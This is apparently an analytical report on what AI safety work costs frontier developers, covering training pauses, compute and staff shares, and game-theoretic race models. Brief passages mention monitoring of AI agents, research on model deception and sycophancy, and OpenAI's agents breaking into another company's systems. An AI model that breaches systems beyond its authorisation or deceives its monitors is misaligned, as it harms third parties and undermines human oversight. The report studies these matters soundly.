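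But these results don't show how fast the companies would have moved without the safety work. Suppose progress would have been 2.4 times as fast as before, and safety measures reduced it to twice as fast. METR would have found the same doubling if the measures had not slowed progress at all. Researchers were also getting more help from AI over the same period, which could easily have hidden a slowdown of this size.

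The timing also limits the evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered October, before the delay to pretraining began. Claude Fable 5.2 was already on the market in November, so a delay to its successor could not have affected its ranking. OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, but the loss figures measure pretraining, so they might have looked much the same however much the pause set OpenAI back.

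A ranking also can't show a slowdown that the leading companies share. If OpenAI and Anthropic both lost a month, they could still be first and second, with weaker models than they would have had. Developers with more capable models also have more reason to pause. OpenAI slowed down in August partly because Astra was so capable. Pauses will therefore tend to occur at the most advanced companies even if every pause sets its developer back.

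OpenAI could make a better comparison from its own records, because similar projects ran under different restrictions while it was moving research jobs into more secure environments. Comparing their progress would give a rough estimate of the time lost, although the order was not random, since safety research moved first. Anthropic could compare its next model's release date and test scores with the plans it had before November, but it would still have to estimate how much its researchers had improved the model during the extra six weeks.

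## How developers divide money, staff and computing between safety and capability

A pause diverts resources for a few weeks. How a developer divides its chips, staff and money during the rest of the year probably matters more, but outsiders know much less about it.

### The shares that developers have disclosed

The most specific figure comes from Anthropic. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development computing from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems used about 12%.

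The 6% leaves out the computing that serves customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing is smaller. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research and development took between half and three quarters of the total, safety took between 3% and 4.5%. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's figure to a longer period.

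Small differences in the share spent on safety involve a lot of money. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. If it spent the full amount, the difference between 3% and 4.5% would be about $8.5 billion.

OpenAI, Google and Meta have apparently published no equivalent figure. Estimates that Gan cites put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but they don't separate out safety work. The leading developers also don't disclose their total safety budgets or payrolls. Independent indexes don't provide these figures either. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose 2025 editions gave no company more than a C+, grades what companies do and disclose, not how much they spend.

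According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, outside evaluators from several organisations will work inside the company and monitor metrics such as these. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down.

### What counts as safety

Computing is a poor measure of effort in some kinds of safety work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing than frontier training, so the 6% does not represent its whole safety effort. For example, a team studying how a model represents deception might need many skilled people but little computing.

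In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the company's effort more broadly and without a figure, writing that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them and advocating regulation. Advocacy and public information take staff time but hardly any computing, so counting them as safety work would raise safety's share of the payroll but barely change its share of computing.

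Monitoring is harder to classify, because one company might count it as safety work while another might treat it as ordinary IT security or a cost of running agents. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that AI agents made on its systems in August 2026, and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of their actions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so most urgent.

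The share of computing that a developer devotes to safety can vary greatly with the definition used. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing and uses 700 for research and development. Those 700 include 30 units for alignment research, 20 for safety tests, 10 for safety training and 60 for monitoring its own agents. Alignment research is 3% of all its computing, while the four items together are about 17% of its research and development computing. The company could accurately call either figure its safety share.

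### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people, over four years. It set up a team for this under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

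The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total a year later, 5% after two years and 2.5% after three. Even a developer who kept such a promise to the letter could end up devoting a very small share to safety. (The 20% overhead that OpenAI estimated for monitoring in August 2026 is unrelated to the pledge.)

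The episode is good evidence that an announced share does not reliably indicate the actual share. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's total safety effort, because other teams also worked on safety and the company has greatly expanded its monitoring since then.

### Anthropic's staff move

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei gave figures for staff as well as time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

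Moving existing staff to safety work sets a company back more than hiring 100 new safety researchers, at least at first. The company loses people who know how to build its models, and they may need months to become as productive in their new work. But they know the training systems well, which helps in securing them. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley listed the staff move among several costly actions in the essay and used it to argue that Anthropic was doing more than delaying a training run.

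The timing somewhat reduces the loss to capability work. Pretraining of the next model was put off until January, so the work that some pretraining staff left was less urgent. According to Rojas, Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale internal research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all". The loss will be larger if the staff stay in their new jobs when the large training runs resume.

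Safety's share of the technical staff after the move can't be calculated without knowing how many people worked in each group beforehand. If 1,000 people worked on capability and 300 on safety (invented figures), moving 150 to safety would raise its share from 23% to 35%. If the groups instead had 3,000 and 900 people, the same move would raise it from 23% to only 27%.

### Customers or research: who gives up the computing

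Unless a developer buys more computing, it can only give more to safety by taking it from capability research or from customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare these two sources. In the model, a regulator decides how a single laboratory divides its computing during a period of very rapid progress that starts with AI that can automate coding and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Capability research gets 50% of the computing, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and total computing doubles every six months.

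The main assumptions are:

- The pace of capability research rises with the square root of its computing. Halving its share delays the end of the period by about four months.
- Half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing, because the laboratory learns from studying models it already uses. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share.
- Customers value computing at a diminishing rate, also according to a square root, and value better models.
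- Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Safety knowledge K reduces the danger at each moment by a factor of e^(−K). At the normal 5% share, K grows by about 0.086 a month, so eight months of safety work halve the remaining danger. If safety's share is s, learning runs at

½ + ½√(s / 5%)

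times the normal speed. Raising s from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%, even though it nearly triples the computing.

The total hazard H is the sum of the danger over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−H). The table shows the results if that probability is 75% at full speed.

| Rule | Research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
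|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, most safety work early | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51% |

Early safety work protects everything that comes afterwards. The services customers give up for it are also worth less, because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the early-spending rule reduces it to 14%.

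Computing taken from capability research for safety cuts hazard by about 25% more per unit than computing taken from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability. But it also delays the end of capability research, when the chips used for that research become free for other uses. The loss to customers from this delay depends on how many of those chips could serve them. If all of them could, taking computing from customers is better, because it removes 0.084 of hazard per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. If none of them could, taking it from research is better, because it removes 0.111. The two options are equal when customers would receive 63.5% of all computing after the research ends.

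That answer depends on the inputs. If research starts with more than 64% of the computing, taking computing from research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if all the research chips could later serve customers. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would favour taking the computing from research. However, that figure includes free users and internal use, so research's true share could be below 64%. Taking computing from research also becomes the less harmful option if society is willing to accept a much larger loss of services, because each further cut hurts customers more. The way customers value computing matters even more. Replacing the square root with a fourth root raises the break-even point from 63.5% to 240%, which means research should always contribute.

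The probabilities are outputs of the model, and nobody has measured them. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the group judged that a stricter safety regime would reduce the figure to 40%. Gan interprets that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is in the model. The falls from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14% are the same result at two scales, since total hazard drops by about 49% in both. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, the drop would be smaller. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, and it represents rivals only through the 12-month deadline, although Gan has a separate model of competing laboratories.

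The model is useful for comparing where safety resources could come from, which policy proposals often leave vague. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, developers should have incentives to move resources from it either to customers and new applications or to making the research safer. Those resources would come from capability research. A minimum safety share, which other groups have proposed, would let the developer choose what to cut, and a developer short of revenue might well prefer to cut research.

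### How much spending would be justified

Gan's model takes the acceptable sacrifice as given. The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how large it should be. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. On that basis, a 1% risk of death is worth avoiding at a cost of

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than a year of US output per person, about $85,000. Spread over ten years it would be $10,000 a year, or about 12% of output, and over 20 years about 6%.

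The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. It is not yet a recommended budget, because spending might remove only part of the risk, or none. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) first makes a cautious estimate, assuming that spending 1% more cuts the risk by 0.01% of its size, that the risk is 1%, and that a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its output.

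In his full model, the effectiveness of spending can change as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable. These figures exclude the welfare of future generations. Giving weight to a future population the size of today's raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

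Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. On average, the best share of output to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%, and in 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. In the baseline, the best share would be zero if the risk were a tenth as large.

Actual spending is far below the low end of Jones's range. He told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, or more than $310 billion a year. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, excluding the donation charge, were about $15.5 billion, or $62 billion a year at that rate. If safety took 6% of all operating costs, rather than 6% of research computing alone, it would come to $3.7 billion a year. Ten companies of Anthropic's size with the same share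 would together spend about an eighth of Jones's minimum.

Jones's figure is for society as a whole, not an estimate of what one developer can afford, so it could include government research, protection against engineered viruses and anything else that reduces the risk. The argument's main weakness is that there is very little evidence of how effective the spending would be. A field with few experienced researchers might struggle to use $310 billion in a year, and the first few billion would probably do far more good than the last. Still, the figure is so far above what developers appear to spend now that even much less optimistic assumptions would justify spending more.

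### Whether the two budgets are separate

A dollar spent on safety is often only partly lost to capability, although the arithmetic so far counts it as a full loss. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety research, and the results help capability 30% as much as $100 million of capability research would have. The developer then loses the equivalent of $70 million of capability research. If the results help capability at least as much as capability research would have, the developer loses nothing. This is roughly what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with human feedback, and its contractors preferred a small trained version's answers to those of the much larger original.

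Another example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles, so people have to label fewer of them. Anthropic developed the method to make models safer, but its *Core Views on AI Safety* also lists it among early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, because it reduces the company's dependence on human feedback.

Spending on capability can help safety too. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, argues that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Researchers need a very capable model to study how such a model deceives its monitors. The argument has merit, but it could justify counting almost any capability spending as safety spending. A fair test is whether the developer would have bought the same thing if it had no interest in safety. Developers would clearly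 have paid for most large training runs anyway, so those runs don't belong in the safety budget.

Overlap between safety and capability reduces the developer's cost, but it can also reduce the benefit to everyone else. If a safety project brings forward dangerous capabilities, some of its protection only offsets the added danger. And if a model's safety score would have risen anyway as models improved, paying to raise it achieves little. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how common this was by combining many models' results on ordinary tests into a single score for general capability, then checking how closely safety scores followed it.

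Scores on many safety tests, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, closely followed models' general capability. A company could therefore have presented ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Other tests didn't follow this pattern. For instance, more capable models looked less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. The correlations show only that a developer needs no separate budget to improve scores on tests like those of truthfulness, not that truthfulness is unimportant.

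Refusing harmful requests seems to be a separate matter, since the reasoning training that Huang and colleagues studied made a model more capable but less safe. Developers have to devote resources to this kind of safety because it doesn't improve automatically with capability.

The overlap also makes spending rules harder to design. Gan tested fixed rules under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. When safety work did not advance capability, a rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice for a regulator who knew which assumption was true. When safety work did advance capability, the gap reached 5.9 points if the freed chips could serve customers. In that case safety work causes less delay and costs customers less, so an informed regulator could have required more of it.

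### Safety research by AI systems

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves, which could make it much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set agents at Anthropic to work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that agents can help with problems where a score shows whether a method worked, but weaker evidence that they can do so in frontier models or for failures that nobody yet knows how to measure.

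Judging which research is worth doing has proved harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so even the best result was not clearly better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Judgement about safety research evidently doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable.

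This limits the saving. Suppose running experiments accounts for 70% of a project's cost and human judgement for the other 30%. If AI makes the experiments ten times cheaper, the total falls to 37% of what it was, and judgement makes up about four fifths of that. Even if the experiments became free, the total would fall only to 30%. Costs could rise again if agents produced so many proposals that experts had to spend longer choosing among them.

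Automation also makes capability research cheaper. By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. Safety's share of the budget will fall only if automation cuts the cost of safety research faster than safety needs grow. Lifland does not think developers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for what he calls their "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. If he is right, automation will let developers do more safety research for the same money, but they will still need a large safety budget for years.

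## How competition raises the private cost of safety

If a developer spends $20 million a year running a monitor, and some customers leave for a rival that is cheaper or faster because it doesn't run one, the monitor costs the developer more than $20 million a year. The extra loss depends on what other developers do, so a developer can't work out the full cost of a safety measure from its own accounts alone.

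### A measure that neither developer would adopt alone

Suppose developers A and B each earn $100 million a year and are considering the same safety measure, which costs $20 million a year. If only one adopts it, that developer loses $30 million of profit to the other. Each developer that skips the measure also raises the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, which costs A and B an expected $15 million each. The table gives the resulting profits in millions of dollars, with A's first. All figures are invented.

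| | B keeps the measure | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the measure | 80, 80 | 35, 115 |
| A skips it | 115, 35 | 70, 70 |

Both companies prefer 80 to 70, so both would accept a rule that required the measure. Without a rule, each earns 35 more by skipping it, whatever the other does, so both skip it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The measure costs a developer $20 million if both adopt it but $50 million if it adopts the measure alone.

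Write c for the running cost, b for the profit lost to a rival and h for the expected harm that each skipper does to each company. Skipping pays when c + b is greater than h, and both companies are better off keeping the measure when 2h is greater than c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

c/2 < h < c + b

which here means a harm between $10 million and $50 million. If customers never switched, b would be zero and the range would shrink to between $10 million and $20 million. Competition thus widens the range of worthwhile measures that developers will skip.

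The game changes if one careless developer is enough to do most of the damage. Suppose the first developer to skip the measure costs each company $60 million, and the second adds only $10 million. If B keeps the measure, A earns $80 million by keeping it and $70 million by skipping it. If B skips it, A earns $30 million by skipping it too and loses $10 million by keeping it. Each developer now does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Developers in a stag hunt have reason to keep the measure if they are confident that their rivals will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by skipping it.

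People who favour racing usually describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that they may overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, calculates where the boundary lies. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither builds it, both get zero. The winner of a race gains W if it keeps control of its AI, and both sides lose D if it doesn't, which happens with probability p. A side that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD, so it prefers a mutual pause when

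p > W/(W + D)

The threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if losing control is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, because each side still does better by building if the other side builds.

The calculation is sound, but its result depends on whose losses D includes. For a government, D could include the lives of its citizens. A company that counts only its shareholders' money can lose no more than its own value. If winning would multiply that value several times, the threshold is well above 50%. One commenter on the essay added that a leader who expects superintelligent AI to cure ageing has a very strong personal reason to build it quickly.

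Some executives' statements fit a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These answers are weak evidence of a stag hunt, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. A better test is whether a company would keep to a pause that it could secretly break.

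### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

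Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se, because the gain is e and the AI has to work. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the probability of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

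se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, s is 2/5, so the probability of disaster is 60%. With two teams, s is 1 and there is no risk. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by gambling. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams, and halving it with five teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

The risk rises if teams know more. The table gives the probability of disaster, again with μ = 2 and e = 1.

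| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut precautions, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. More teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting precautions. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut precautions in that case and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

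The model's main weakness is that each team chooses only once. Real developers can see when a rival cuts corners or slows down, and respond.

### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

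In the model, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI until the market passes a critical size, beyond which they race even though they expect to lose. In an invented example, reaching AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 200, and otherwise the winner gains 100. A firm that reaches AGI expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, while a firm that watches a rival reach it expects −80. Every firm would prefer that no firm reached AGI, but if one is going to, each would rather be that firm. Dziuda made the same point to UChicago Harris, saying a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they had taken part. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may support regulation because it relieves this pressure, which could explain why some executives ask for rules while investing billions in the race.

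The critical size also determines how firms' resources affect safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of the extra on precautions, but above the critical size they make it more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms. The model also implies that one firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to more safety, which is a more hopeful result than the payoff table gives.

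### Slowing down when a rival can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop capability at any time, from 0 (paused) to 1 (racing). Safety improves at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

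Suppose a firm slows from full speed to g, so that it just keeps pace with safety. If its rival races on, the firm gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the rival slows down too, the firm gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because it no longer loses ground. Each firm weighs this against the hazard, the rate at which disaster would strike during a race. With g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the two amounts are 1 and 0.5, which produce three cases:

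- If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, keeping pace is stable and permanent racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't.

The middle case is close to a stag hunt. Below a hazard of 0.5, the firms have no dilemma, since racing makes both more money even after allowing for the risk of disaster. If time is in years, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within a year, and a hazard of 1 means 63%. Fudenberg and Koh chose the inputs for illustration, but the example shows how much danger a firm may accept if disaster costs it only its future profits. Firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower hazard.

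Secrecy makes it harder for firms to sustain a slower, safer pace. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, the firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the same inputs, a constant hazard and their discount rate of 3, implies that firms can sustain the slower pace at a hazard of 0.9 if they discover each other's progress within about seven months. At a hazard of 0.6, they must discover it within about one month, so firms need to detect cheating sooner when the race looks less dangerous.

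### Impatience, harm to others and the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the incentive to hurry into its parts, using a separate model set in the same 18-month period of rapid progress as Gan's work on dividing computing. Each of N developers keeps safety research at 5% of its computing and chooses how much to spend on capability research. A developer's payoff is the value of the company plus its chance of winning a commercial prize. Both are worth less the later they come, and a catastrophe at any developer destroys them for all. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

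A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. The required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = ½, it comes to about 8.3% a month:

- Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, since a later payoff is worth less.
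- Harm to others adds 0.5 points. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it demands three times the reduction.
- The contest adds 7.5 points, because delay hands rivals a better chance of the prize.

A common rule that maximised the developers' combined payoff would require only 0.25%, because it would count every developer's losses and slow everyone together, which leaves the odds unchanged. In Gan's example, racing carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the probability falls to 6% and the same progress takes 69 months.

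The contest looks so important partly because of how Gan set up the example. He assumed that racing developers put half of their computing into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. Impatience and harm to others explain very little of that speed, so the contest has to explain the rest. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the required reduction falls to 1.7% a month. The contest then explains about 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the original example. (Both figures are averages, because the contest's share depends on whether it is removed before or after the harm to others.)

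In this model, restraint by one developer reduces the risk only modestly. If one of the three cuts its capability research almost to nothing, as the common rule would require, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement under the rule. If all three instead raise safety work from 5% to 25% of their computing, capability research becomes less dangerous, so they do more of it, and the probability falls only to 54%.

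### Where the models disagree

Most of the models predict that more competitors make the race more dangerous. Gan's results for different numbers of developers are:

| Developers | Hazard reduction required for a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total hazard depends on how hard developers race, not on how many there are, so each developer's share of the hazard shrinks as more join. If each developer instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the contest's effect peaks at three developers, and each may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

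Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, although they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan lets each new firm bring its own computing. The exception in Armstrong and colleagues depends on weak teams being the only ones that gamble. That seems a poor fit for the AI industry, where leading developers publish test scores and can see how close their rivals are. The prediction that more competitors raise total risk is therefore fairly robust, but the size of the effect is unknown.

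The findings on information conflict more sharply. Knowing more about rivals raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model but helps firms slow down in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The results differ because teams in the first model choose only once, so they use information to judge when cutting corners is to their advantage. Firms in the second can keep adjusting, which is closer to how AI companies behave. They can also use information to respond to a rival that speeds up, which makes speeding up less attractive. But transparency can also do harm if firms doubt each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't restart, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection can then make each firm wait for the other to stop first.

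Sharing findings has a different effect from revealing progress. In Gan's model, developers slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Any delay in publishing or private research brings back some of the competition, so companies seem unlikely to meet this condition voluntarily.

The models also differ on whether greater danger slows the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, high enough risk rules out permanent racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because the same loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy. This is reasonable if a developer expects the catastrophe to be equally likely whoever deploys first, but not if the developer can make it less likely by slowing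 down, which is more plausible for a company with a clear lead than for one of several close rivals.

### How people and companies behave

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on 338 people. Pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each of at least five rounds. An unsafe choice earned a player more immediately and moved them 1.5 steps instead of one, but it raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

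The researchers predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that cautious people would make safer choices, but the results supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one, other things being equal. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices after both had played safe, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

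One would expect players in a stag hunt to copy their opponents. However, the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a shared danger. Executives also have far more money at stake and far more time to think than the players did.

Companies react when a rival gets ahead. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests. He moved resources from other planned products to respond, so the episode is evidence of competitive pressure but not of reduced safety work.

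More direct evidence came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained that restraint by one developer "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept advancing. The company's growth had probably also made a pause more expensive, and in the payoff table a higher b makes a developer more likely to skip precautions.

Kaplan's explanation, though, is about the benefit of pausing, while the payoff table is about the cost, and the models only partly support his claim. In Gan's example, one developer's restraint lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it also leads rivals to slow down. A company under competitive pressure has an incentive to believe that a costly promise would have achieved nothing, and its own account can't show whether that belief or the pressure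 came first.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted costly training delays in late 2026, though no law or agreement required them to. This is evidence that skipping precautions isn't always in a company's interest, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma above.

One explanation is that the delays slowed the companies less than they appeared to, as Lifland's estimate that Anthropic lost two or three days of progress suggests. Another is that the companies were protecting themselves. The formal models assume that a disaster harms every developer equally, but when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the lawsuit and much of the damage to reputation fell on OpenAI. Suppose that in the payoff table a developer that skips the measure also faces an expected loss of $40 million from its own accidents. Skipping then earns $75 million instead of $115 million if the rival keeps the measure,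 and $30 million instead of $70 million if the rival skips it. Keeping the measure still earns $80 million and $35 million in those two cases, so both developers keep it without any agreement.

Anthropic's delay partly fits this explanation, because a stolen model would be a loss to the company as well as a danger to everyone else. The delays are therefore good evidence that developers will slow down to guard against accidents that would hurt them in particular, but much weaker evidence that a developer would accept the same delay alone to reduce a risk it shares with everyone.

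## Agreements and rules that make rivals share the cost

A developer that would not slow down alone might slow down if its rivals had to as well. In the earlier payoff table, a rule that binds both developers cuts the cost of a safety measure from $50 million a year to $20 million, because neither loses $30 million of profit to the other. Each developer still pays the running cost, and if the rule requires a delay, each still releases its models late.

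Gan's model of three competing developers illustrates the effect on risk. In the model, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if one developer or all three accept a limit, with times calculated from Gan's formula.

| Limit on capability research | Risk if one developer obeys | Risk if all three obey | Length of the period if all obey |
|---|---|---|---|
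| 10% of computing | 68% | 52% | 28 months |
| 5% of computing | 65% | 40% | 33 months |

The 10% limit lowers the risk more than three times as much when all three developers keep to it as when only one does, but mostly because three developers slow down instead of one. Sharing the limit makes a bigger difference to each developer's chance of winning the commercial prize. A developer that kept to the limit alone would finish about ten months behind its rivals, and its chance of winning would fall from a third to about a fifth. If all three kept to it, each would still have a one-in-three chance.

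### When rivals will cooperate

A rule that everyone would like to exist may still be one that everyone wants to break. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make developers more likely to keep to it:

- High trust: each expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside: all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
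- Low exposure: a developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- Low advantage: a developer gains little by cheating on the others.
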